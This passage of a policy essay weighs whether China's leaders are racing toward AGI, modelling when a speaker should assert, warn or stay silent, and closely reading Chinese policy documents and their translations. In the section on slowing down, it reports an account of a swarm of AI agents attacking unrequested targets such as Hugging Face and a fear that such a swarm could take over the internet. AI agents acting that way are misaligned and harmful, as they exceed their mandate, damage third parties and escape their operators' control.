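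The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Those people know what they are deciding and how much a mistake would hurt them. The scientist usually doesn't, because many people will use her result for different purposes.

Jeffrey's reply fits the race claim well. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China's leaders have ordered an urgent effort to reach AGI first. For the head of security at an AI laboratory, that may be more than enough to justify tighter security, which would also keep out ordinary criminals. A senator deciding whether to repeal safety rules so that American companies can move faster should want a much higher probability. If the analyst says only that China is racing, or that it isn't, neither of them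 gets the probability they need to make their decision.

Rudner anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis, in this case that the probability is 20%. The analyst could have spent another month reading Party documents, and her decision to stop depended on how much a mistake would matter. Douglas's point about the rat livers also applies, because any probability depends on earlier choices about how to classify the evidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. Such advisers have to communicate in particular forms, and Steele argues that for pragmatic reasons they can't avoid value judgments. For example, an analyst whose briefing template offers only "likely" and "unlikely" must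 decide which way to round.

These replies show that giving a probability doesn't free the analyst from value judgments. But they are a poor defence of flat assertion, which requires all the same judgments and also a judgment about whether the probability is high enough to assert the claim. If she gives a rough probability range and says how she classified the ambiguous documents, other people can redo her work with different value judgments.

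### The threshold

Sometimes a speaker does have to choose between saying something and saying nothing. Suppose that she can only assert the race claim flatly or stay silent. If she asserts it and China isn't racing, the false alarm costs F. If she stays silent and China is racing, the missed warning costs M. Getting it right costs nothing. If the probability that China is racing is p, then asserting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and silence has an expected cost of pM. Asserting is better when

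(1 − p)F < pM, or equivalently, when p > F/(F + M).

If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed warning (F = 3, M = 1), the threshold is 0.75. If a missed warning is three times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 3), it is 0.25. Two speakers who agree about every Chinese document and both put the probability at 0.6 can therefore disagree about whether to make the claim. With the first pair of values, asserting has an expected loss of 1.2 and silence 0.6, so the speaker should stay silent. With the second pair, asserting has an expected loss of 0.4 and silence 1.8, so the speaker should make the claim.

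These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but the formula helps show what belongs in each cost. F and M should include harm to everyone, since a speaker such as the head of an AI company might profit from a false alarm. They should include only harm that the assertion would cause or prevent. If laboratories were going to improve their security anyway, a speaker can't count the thefts prevented as a benefit of her warning.

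Doubters need a threshold too. If talking people out of necessary preparations would be three times as bad as leaving a false alarm uncorrected, a doubter should be more than 75% confident that China isn't racing before flatly denying that it is.

### What a false alarm would cost

Most of the harm from wrongly saying that China is racing would come from what governments and companies did to win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A race would therefore leave less time and money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Secrecy would also make public debate about the risks harder. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of losing might tolerate "a double-digit risk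 of losing control". Wang himself had run a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", Transformer reports.

Americans already cite China as a reason not to slow AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen did so in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. In September 2026, Trump called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

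But people can believe in the race without relaxing safety work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, compared with an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power. If that is roughly right, even someone certain that China is racing has little reason to oppose those measures. How much a false alarm harms safety depends on whether listeners accept this, and the statements by Trump and Andreessen suggest that influential people don't.

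A false alarm could also reduce cooperation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to use a dialogue in September 2026 to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and to start discussing how to slow development. That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

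In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who use such labels. He cites research finding that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, but concedes that it studied the public, not political leaders. Leaders may be less sensitive to such descriptions. KPBS reported that Trump and Xi were still expected to discuss AI governance later that month, and Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal, and the same could be true of AI.

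### How a false claim could come true

The worst result of a false alarm might be a Chinese race toward AGI that would not otherwise have happened. International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe because of them and responds, and both end up in more danger.

Suppose China isn't racing, but American officials become convinced that it is. They start a national AGI programme, tighten export controls and drop rules that slow their own companies. They see these steps as defensive, but Chinese leaders can't be sure of that, because the same models and data centres could serve either defence or attack. The danger is also hard to measure since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Chinese leaders who thought AGI was distant now see a rival spending as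 if it were close and decisive, so they begin a crash programme of their own. American officials discover the programme and cite it as proof that they were right all along.

This can happen even if both governments would prefer that nobody raced. Suppose each scores 4 if neither races, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If the probability that the other side will race is q, then holding back is worth 4(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q. Racing is better when q exceeds 1/3. A Chinese leader who sees a 20% chance that America will race should therefore hold back. If American speeches and budgets raise his estimate to 40%, he should race, even though his goals have not changed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, accept that it might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think that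 this certainty is implausible and that each side can influence the other's choice.

The logic of the dilemma is much easier to show than evidence that American race talk has changed Chinese policy. The replies to Amodei came within two days, so Beijing clearly follows what prominent Americans say. A top Chinese security official also published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. But neither the replies nor the essay reveals a new programme or a change in priorities. Rendall and colleagues predict that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold, but they also judge that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. If they are right, years of American race talk have not yet produced a visible Chinese race, so the effect may be weak, slow or hidden.

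It is hard to separate the effect of American talk about a race from the effect of American actions. If Beijing did spend heavily on AI, it might be responding to export controls, and it might have done the same if no American had mentioned a race. Mixed signals could also weaken the effect of the talk. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country in a race. Better evidence would be a Chinese leadership document that gave American AGI plans as a reason for a new effort, or a change in funding that came soon after a particular American announcement and had no other obvious cause.

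Critics of the race claim who argue that American rhetoric is driving China to race are also making a claim about what China's leaders intend. They need the same kind of evidence as someone who claims that China was already racing. The mechanism is plausible enough to include in F as a risk, but not as an established effect.

A needless American sprint toward AGI could also frighten Beijing into something worse than a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but they think it might take that risk if it saw the rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

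### What a missed warning would cost

Suppose instead that China's leaders have secretly ordered an all-out effort to reach AGI first, and that nobody in America says so. Congress doesn't debate a response, and agencies make no contingency plans. When the news comes out, they have to decide everything at once, in the kind of fear that leads people to drop precautions. So the people who worry most about a reckless race also have a reason to want an early warning.

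A wrong judgment might also lose time. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that every month of lead matters for safety as well as for power, because the greatest danger is a tight race in which neither side dares to be careful. A country that is well ahead has time to stop and fix a problem. In a 2026 essay with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, America leads by 12 to 24 months in one scenario, after it tightens chip controls and cracks down on copying, while in the other Chinese laboratories nearly catch up. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, and its scenarios are arguments for a policy rather than measurements.

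Poor protection of American models is the easiest of these harms to document. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million interactions with its Claude models. The alleged purpose was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. American security agencies made a similar accusation in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

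But the case for protecting models barely depends on the race claim. A company that wants a cheap chatbot has reason to copy a better one, and a government may steal technology without any plan to build AGI. A speaker who wants laboratories to improve their security can cite the direct evidence of copying without saying anything about the Politburo's goals, so M is smaller than it first appears.

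### The limit on slowing down

Amodei's essay is an interesting test case because he takes both costs seriously. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, as AI systems increasingly helped build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He therefore called for companies to improve their models more slowly, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

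He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. As Bauschard explains the argument, the second step is limited because democracies acting without China can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, the Chinese projects move ahead, take the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and may give China the means to "militarily dominate democracies".

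This argument assumes less than the claim that China's leadership is racing toward AGI. It works if Chinese developers keep improving their models for commercial reasons and the Party could use the results, even if the leadership hasn't ordered anyone to reach AGI first. Amodei's argument for a limit therefore gives no reason to believe that Beijing is racing, and it could still hold if Beijing isn't.

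Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. He asks what exactly China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that drones require factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as AI. He also accuses Amodei of treating AI as hard to control in general but as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. This last criticism is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI too, and that military domination is the danger if they don't.

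How far democracies can slow down also depends on how much China relies on learning from their work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers lose half a month for every month America slows down, because they have less to copy. A six-month lead would then last through a slowdown of twelve months rather than six. ChinaTalk also concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also expects a domestic slowdown to leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and steal.

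*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this gives it room to slow down. The paper considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while America couldn't. The Chinese leadership's intentions would then matter a great deal. Scattered Chinese companies are no match for the American total, but a government determined to reach AGI first might put their chips to work on a single project. An American company with a quarter of its country's computing power would have only a little more than twice as much as all of China combined. Evidence that Beijing was pooling chips would be a good reason to reconsider how far to slow down.

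### Whether precaution justifies a flat assertion

The precautionary argument for the race claim is that a Chinese victory could be catastrophic and irreversible, so people should sound the alarm without waiting for proof. The formula seems to support this, because the threshold would be only 1% if a missed warning were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But at that threshold, a speaker who thought there was a 2% chance that China was racing would have to say that it is, even though she is almost sure it isn't.

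Precaution can also be a reason not to say that China is racing toward AGI. Rendall and colleagues argue that people shouldn't ignore the risk of losing control of AI, even if they think it probably won't happen, because the result could be human extinction. If a false alarm could start a race that ended that way, it could do as much harm as a missed warning, and the risk of catastrophe no longer favours speaking. Precaution is a better reason for measures that help whether or not China is racing, such as laboratory security and safety research.

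The formula gave such a strange result because it allowed only a flat assertion or silence. A speaker can also warn that a Chinese race is possible, describe the signs and recommend precautions. In the table below, a missed warning is again three times as bad as a false alarm. The other numbers are based on the assumption that a warning does less harm than a flat assertion if China isn't racing, and prevents most of the damage if it is.

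| What the speaker does | Cost if China isn't racing | Cost if China is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts flatly that it is racing | 1 | 0 |
| Warns that it may be racing | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 3 |

With these costs, warning of a race is better than silence once the probability of one is above about 0.09, but flatly asserting it is better than warning only when the probability is above 0.6. When silence was the only alternative, the threshold for asserting was 0.25. So even if a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm, a speaker who thinks there is a 40% chance of a Chinese race does best to warn of it rather than assert it.

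The campaigner complains that nobody listens to "may". If a warning therefore prevented only a sixth of the damage, its entry in the racing column would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, and a warning would never be the best choice. Silence would be best below a probability of 0.25, and a flat assertion above it. This is the best case for exaggerating, but it depends on listeners ignoring warnings and believing assertions. Once they learn that a speaker says "China is racing" whenever she thinks the chance is above 25%, they have no reason to take it more seriously than "may", and they will probably discount her next alarm as well.

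Precaution therefore justifies a warning on fairly weak evidence, but not a flat assertion. Even a probability above 0.6 wouldn't justify a flat assertion by itself, because the norms of assertion still apply, and a speaker who thinks something is probably true can say "probably". If she worries that Congress will ignore her warning, she can ask for something specific. "There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that Beijing will pool its chips for a single AGI project, and we have no plan for that" gives a committee something to act on, and it would still have been reasonable to say if Beijing never pooled its chips.

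## Reading Chinese policy documents

The thresholds in the last section help only someone who can put a rough probability on the claim that China is racing toward AGI. Most people start with Chinese state documents, because they are free and many are available in English. Readers of the same half-dozen texts still reach opposite conclusions, partly because they translate one term differently and partly because they rely on different passages. Five questions are worth asking about each text.

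1. Who issued it? A sentence from the Politburo has more authority than a city's action plan, but it usually contains far less detail.
2. What does it oblige anyone to do? A number, a deadline or a named agency binds more than an exhortation does. Verbs matter too. Planners who want a machine write 研制 (develop) or 构建 (build), and they commit themselves to less with 探索 (explore) or 重视 (attach importance to).
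3. What are the exact Chinese words?
4. What did later documents and official commentary make of those words? Central texts are often terse, and lower bodies and Party newspapers fill them in.
5. What does it leave out? An omission is informative only if the document would normally have covered the missing subject.

### The two meanings of 通用人工智能

The Chinese term that causes the most confusion, 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"), is ambiguous in Chinese as well as in translation. In the philosophical article *论通用人工智能之"通"*, Yan distinguishes two senses of "general". It can mark a contrast with specialised AI, which works only in one domain, or it can mean that a system resembles human intelligence. A chatbot that writes poems, contracts and computer code is general in the first sense, whether or not it resembles human intelligence.

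Chinese academics use 通用人工智能 both for today's large models and for AGI as something distinct from them. In a note dated 12 April 2023, Zhang (2023), a professor at Peking University, complained that 通用人工智能 needs so much computing power and data that amateurs can't take part, and wrote that a country like China must have people who really build such models. He was evidently thinking of large models like the one behind ChatGPT. *从基础智能到通用智能*, a survey of the field by Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), prints "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" beside the Chinese term and discusses it separately from today's generative AI. Liu, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, finds no consistent definition among technical writers and urges policymakers to weigh the rival ways of talking about it.

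The reader has to look at the surrounding text, because a dictionary won't show which sense is meant. If the document contrasts the term with 专用 (specialised) AI, it probably means general-purpose AI. If the document compares it with human thought, or describes it as something researchers don't yet know how to achieve, the stronger sense is more likely.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council sent *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to every provincial government and ministry with the instruction to "please carefully implement" it, so officials across the country had to act on it. According to MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*, the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to produce 150 billion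 yuan of output by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. China could meet all three output targets by selling face recognition and factory software, without developing AGI.

*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), an essay in the newsletter High Capacity, reports that the plan mentions 通用人工智能 only once, in passing. The phrase, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI"), names a research topic. Its inclusion shows that the planners thought general AI, in one sense or the other, deserved some theoretical work, but the phrase sets no deadline for AGI and assigns nobody to build anything.

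### The Politburo's sentence and the newspaper's explanation

In late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the readout of a Politburo meeting included the words 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. This roughly means that China should attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation and attach importance to guarding against risks. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that no previous Politburo readout had promoted general AI.

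The sentence is important because of who issued it, but it names no agency, budget or date. It also uses the same verb, 重视, for risk as for development, so a reader who finds urgency in the first instruction should find it in the last one too. Many English readers couldn't have known that the key term was ambiguous. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), a Malaysian newspaper report, translated it as "artificial general intelligence" without comment. Heide lists three translations used in different contexts, and quotes a definition from the state-run Economic Daily, which describes a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That could mean either a very good chatbot or a machine that thinks like a person.

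A follow-up article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, took the Politburo's phrase as its title. Both Chan and the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate treat the article as evidence for the milder meaning, because it contrasts general AI with specialised AI that can do only particular tasks. It does draw that contrast, but in the passage Chan quotes, the newspaper also says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can draw inferences "like a human" (像人一样). Neither Chan nor the Skeptic discusses this wording. Strong AI is a common name for human-level machine intelligence.

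The article's example supports the milder sense. It describes a system that combines text, images and speech, and handles a new task by recalling similar ones, which is close to what developers of large models were promising in 2023. The newspaper also put general AI in its "early stages", according to ChinaTalk, which suggests something that had already begun. The writer probably had large models in mind and expected them to become more like people. The article is therefore poor evidence that the Politburo had either ordered work on a machine that could outthink humans or ruled one out.

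ChinaTalk's Believer cites a later article in the same newspaper. In February 2025, Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote of a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". If general AI and strong AI are the same thing, Gao thought it still lay ahead. But he is one scientist writing two years after the meeting, so his article is better evidence of what the Party's newspaper would print than of what the Politburo meant.

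### Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai

The city of Beijing responded to the Politburo within weeks by issuing the 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施 ("Several Measures to Promote the Innovative Development of General AI in Beijing") and a plan for partnerships between companies. In Heide's account of the two documents, the city would combine and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, and look for more in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Nine founding partners would share training data. Officials also wanted model evaluations by independent groups, security reviews for models that could influence public opinion, and research on aligning AI with human intentions (人类意图对齐).

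Heide concludes that China was turning toward the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building. Chan finds that the same measures hardly differ from ordinary AI policy, with "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeable. Both can be right, because Beijing's officials could copy OpenAI's method at the time, training large models, without sharing its goal of reaching AGI. Most of the measures would help anyone who wanted to train a large model.

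One clause supports the stronger sense. The city said it would 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths to general AI", through robots and systems modelled on the brain. Companies already sell the large models that the rest of the document supports, and nobody needs a new path to those, so "general AI" here must mean something beyond them. The document seems to use the term in both senses.

The best local evidence for AGI in the demanding sense is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city of Beijing helped to create in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. It is run by Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, and it aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. The World Robot Conference brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Toward General AI", 2026) records that BIGAI and Peking University set up a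 national key laboratory for general AI in 2023. In 2024 the institute presented a virtual little girl called Tong Tong as the world's first "general intelligent person", and the city included her in its annual work report. The brochure is advertising, but the laboratory's national status is a matter of record. Anyone claiming that the Chinese state supports AGI research should cite BIGAI before any city's subsidy scheme.

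Anhui province, by contrast, seems mainly to have wanted new businesses. It adopted an action plan for general AI covering 2023 to 2025, but a useful hospital chatbot would have satisfied an official carrying out that plan. The province also helped host a national competition for AI applications in the city of Wuhu, which drew more than 300 project teams. Winners could receive provincial subsidies if they set up in Anhui.

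Shanghai's notice of April 2025 is harder to classify. The city's economy and informatisation commission listed embodied (AI with a body, such as a robot), scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general AI. The list might reflect a serious theory that general intelligence needs all of these parts, or it might allow most of the city's AI companies to apply. Without a definition or a test of success, we can't tell from the list which is true.

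### The AI+ opinions of August 2025

The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) also went to all provinces and ministries, and they are much more specific about what the cabinet wants. They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Adoption of a new generation of smart devices and AI agents is supposed to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the opening section, which sets these targets, doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to people, firms or devices. By 2035 China is to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

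Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German think tank MERICS, calls these percentages aspirational. She reports that some observers regard them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. At least one local government has taken up the 90% adoption figure for 2030. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan for the rest of the decade, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (July 2026), includes it along with a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the intelligent economy.

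The opinions do not directly mention AGI, as Chan points out. The omission is informative because the opinions were the cabinet's most important general statement on AI in years and included scientific research among their six fields. If the State Council had wanted every ministry to treat AGI as a national goal, this was an obvious place to say so.

Widespread use of AI could itself be a route to AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that exposing AI to real-world problems in that city supports "China's march to general AI". This is plausible, since robots and agents that fail in factories produce data that a laboratory can't easily generate. The AI+ opinions are compatible with a plan to reach AGI this way, but they give almost no reason to believe that such a plan exists, because a government that wanted only better factories would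 write the same targets.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The plan covers 2026 to 2030 and is the best public guide to what the leadership wants over that period. According to its opening paragraph, its main purposes are to set out "the state's strategic intent" (国家战略意图), define the government's priorities and guide everyone else.

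Soon afterwards, a post on the forum LessWrong was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. It quotes the Chinese text from a government website. After encouraging innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, the plan continues 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". The author thought the planners probably didn't understand what AGI was, because they gave it only half a sentence in a 140-page document. Commenters replied that 通用人工智能 may not mean AGI, and the author accepted that this changed things.

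Specialists haven't agreed on a translation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that the plan even promotes exploring "artificial general intelligence". In the same collection, the writer Johanna Costigan translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI". Journalists could quote either accurately and leave readers with very different impressions, depending on which they chose.

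The plan's next sentence, which promotes 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and models for particular industries, helps a little. Since the planners treat general-purpose models as products to develop now, the general AI whose path they want to explore is probably something more advanced. The phrase also resembles the "new paths" clause in Beijing's 2023 measures, where the stronger sense fitted best. Triolo's translation is therefore defensible, but the word "explore" commits the state to very little.

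The plan uses stronger verbs elsewhere. A box on frontier science calls for scientists to 研制, "develop", a fault-tolerant universal quantum computer. For AI, the same box calls for better chips, new model architectures and safety research, among other things, and doesn't mention AGI. But its brain science entry, in the draft hosted by NPC Observer (*15th Five Year Plan Draft*, 2026), includes the goal 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems". This is a stronger commitment than the sentence in the headlines, and arguably closer to AGI than the "pathways" phrase, which Costigan describes as the closest the plan gets.

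The phrase is also easy to miss because it leaves out 人工 ("artificial"), so a search for 通用人工智能 won't find it. It comes at the end of an entry that is otherwise mostly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, so it may describe a modest research programme despite its ambitious name. According to the notice on the draft, only the version the Congress passes is authoritative, so anyone relying on the phrase should check the final text, Xinhua's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*.

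The plan has 20 headline indicators, and none measures progress toward AGI. The eight binding ones concern schooling, the environment, grain and energy. The closest to an AI indicator is a non-binding target to raise the digital economy's share of GDP from 10.5% to 12.5%. The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for the year, didn't mention AGI either. Costigan infers that Beijing sees general AI as a longer-term interest that isn't pressing enough for a one-year plan.

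The planners use the language of a race. Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's forum, counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan, and notes phrases about winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". But the goal set for officials in the chapter on AI+ is to 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点, "seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications". Another passage calls for 超常规措施, "extraordinary measures", to achieve decisive breakthroughs, and its list of technologies begins with computer chips and machine tools and doesn't include AI. The list is open-ended and advanced AI needs chips, so the omission isn't conclusive. But the public text doesn't order a similarly urgent national effort to build AGI.

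One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a line in a five-year plan matters more than one in the 2017 plan, because provincial leaders' promotions often depend on the five-year plan's priorities. The participant also predicted more concrete documents within months, which is a good test. Chongqing's plan is one of those documents, and it puts targets for adoption and industry size first. Provincial leaders can prove that they have met a 90% target much more easily than that they have explored a path.

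### A close reading of the AGI case

The most thorough argument that these documents show a national pursuit of AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation that publishes the journal China Brief. Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has become a "top-priority project" for the Party, and that Beijing pursues frontier research and wide deployment together because each helps the other.

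Johnson quotes the original Chinese for many key phrases, so readers can check where the term appears in the source and where the article adds it. The table covers the main government sources.

| Source | Words that Johnson cites | Is 通用人工智能 there? | What Johnson concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Mathematical models and theory of general AI; "strong generalization" | Yes, in the first phrase | General intelligence was a core research target |
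| Beijing measures, 2023 | "Exploring new paths toward AGI" | Yes | AGI was an achievable policy objective |
| Shanghai notice, 2025 | Five branches of general AI | Yes | The city had a comprehensive AGI agenda |
| Politburo study session, 2018 | The "uncharted zones" of AI's frontiers | No | The speech presupposed AGI ambitions |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "Win the advantage" | No | The leadership tacitly endorsed AGI |
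| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | General and industry-specific large models | No | AGI was now part of national industrial strategy |
| AI+ opinions, August 2025 | Agents, scientific foundation models | No | The leadership treats AGI as a goal |

After 2017, the sources that contain the term all come from local governments. The plans from Anhui and Inner Mongolia that Johnson also describes are local too. BIGAI and a software centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences are research bodies. None of the central sources after 2017 contains the term, and Johnson infers AGI from other words in them. The claim that AGI is a top priority of the Party's leadership therefore depends on those inferences.

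The weakest inference is Johnson's conclusion that AGI had entered the "operating system" of industrial policy. It is based on the industry ministry telling officials to plan for 通用大模型和行业专用大模型, which means general-purpose large models and large models for particular industries. "General" here distinguishes a model that any business can use from one built for, say, steelmaking. If that were enough to make a model AGI, every general chatbot would already qualify.

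"Generalization" causes a similar problem. In machine learning, a model generalizes if it works on data it hasn't seen before, and engineers want this even from a program that only sorts photographs. The 2017 plan's call for AI with strong generalization is therefore no sign of interest in human-level machines. Johnson, discussing the AI+ opinions, describes 智能原生企业 as firms whose methods are "rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase means only "intelligence-native enterprises". Johnson added the word "general".

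The word "frontier" is a more reasonable basis for the inference. A government that wants the most advanced AI in the world will probably want AGI if it comes to believe AGI is possible, and Johnson is right that supporting adoption doesn't rule out supporting frontier research. But leaders could have asked for frontier breakthroughs in 2018 without having any view on human-level AI, so the request is consistent with both an AGI programme and a large country's ordinary wish to lead in an important technology.

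Johnson quotes 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan, the article's earliest source, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term. More surprisingly, the article omits the Politburo readout of April 2023, the only leadership text from those years known to contain the term. Including it would have strengthened the argument, though Johnson would then have had to address the People's Daily article too.

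The five-year plan, published five months later, partly supports Johnson. It put general AI into a national planning document that the legislature adopted, which is more than Chan could find in the AI+ opinions. But Johnson also expected more prescriptive short-term targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents, and the plan's headline indicators include none of these. Johnson's evidence supports the claim that parts of the Chinese state fund work on general AI and that the leadership wants China at the frontier, but it doesn't support the word "central".

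### The application-first reading

Other specialists think that Beijing mainly wants AI to make the economy more productive. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's AI industrial policy, finds that policy discussion in Beijing is "less abstract" than in Washington and concentrates on uses that serve economic goals. The government wants to have a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Arcesati's account for MERICS is similar but emphasises self-reliance, especially in chips. Chan also co-wrote the RAND study, so the study and his essay are not independent opinions.

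Chan suggests three reasons why Beijing has shown less interest in AGI than Washington. Chinese officials are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI, they doubt that whoever gets there first will keep the advantage, and they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. The AI+ initiative resembles "Internet+", a 2015 programme to spread the internet through the economy. Arcesati also thinks Beijing puts applications first, but she believes it sees AI as more exceptional than Chan suggests. She writes that for the Party leadership AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology", and that it expects AI to help with problems as different as an ageing population and climate change.

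The application-first reading explains most of the text in these documents, including the 2017 output targets, the 2025 adoption targets, Chongqing's plan, and the five-year plan's focus on industrial applications in its most competitive language about AI. It also fits *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (January 2026), a report by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. Chan notes that the report discusses AGI explicitly, but its preface describes the past year as a move from AI that "has ability" to AI that "is useful".

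The view that China is interested only in applications is harder to reconcile with BIGAI, the national key laboratory, Beijing's "new paths" and the plan's brain-inspired systems. A government with only that interest wouldn't need any of them. Chan cites BIGAI as evidence that China isn't hiding its interest in AGI, but he doesn't explain why a state indifferent to AGI would support BIGAI. He also quotes the words "also known as strong AI" without commenting on them.

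His argument that a hidden AGI programme is unlikely has another weakness. It relies partly on official documents discussing 通用人工智能 openly, but he has also argued that the term usually means general-purpose AI in those documents. If so, they show only that Beijing is open about general-purpose AI, which nobody would expect it to hide. His better argument is that a government hiding an AGI programme would probably also stop company heads from talking about AGI in public.

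Chan lists some actions that would make him reconsider, and Beijing may be moving toward one of them. He argued in February 2026 that a government racing to AGI would push its companies to keep their best models closed, but Beijing promotes open models that anyone can download. By that summer, there were public reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of advanced Chinese models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference. Laboratory leaders at the conference said they felt no pressure to close their models, and Xi again praised open source. A restriction would weaken Chan's case somewhat, though a government might also want one for ordinary commercial or security reasons.

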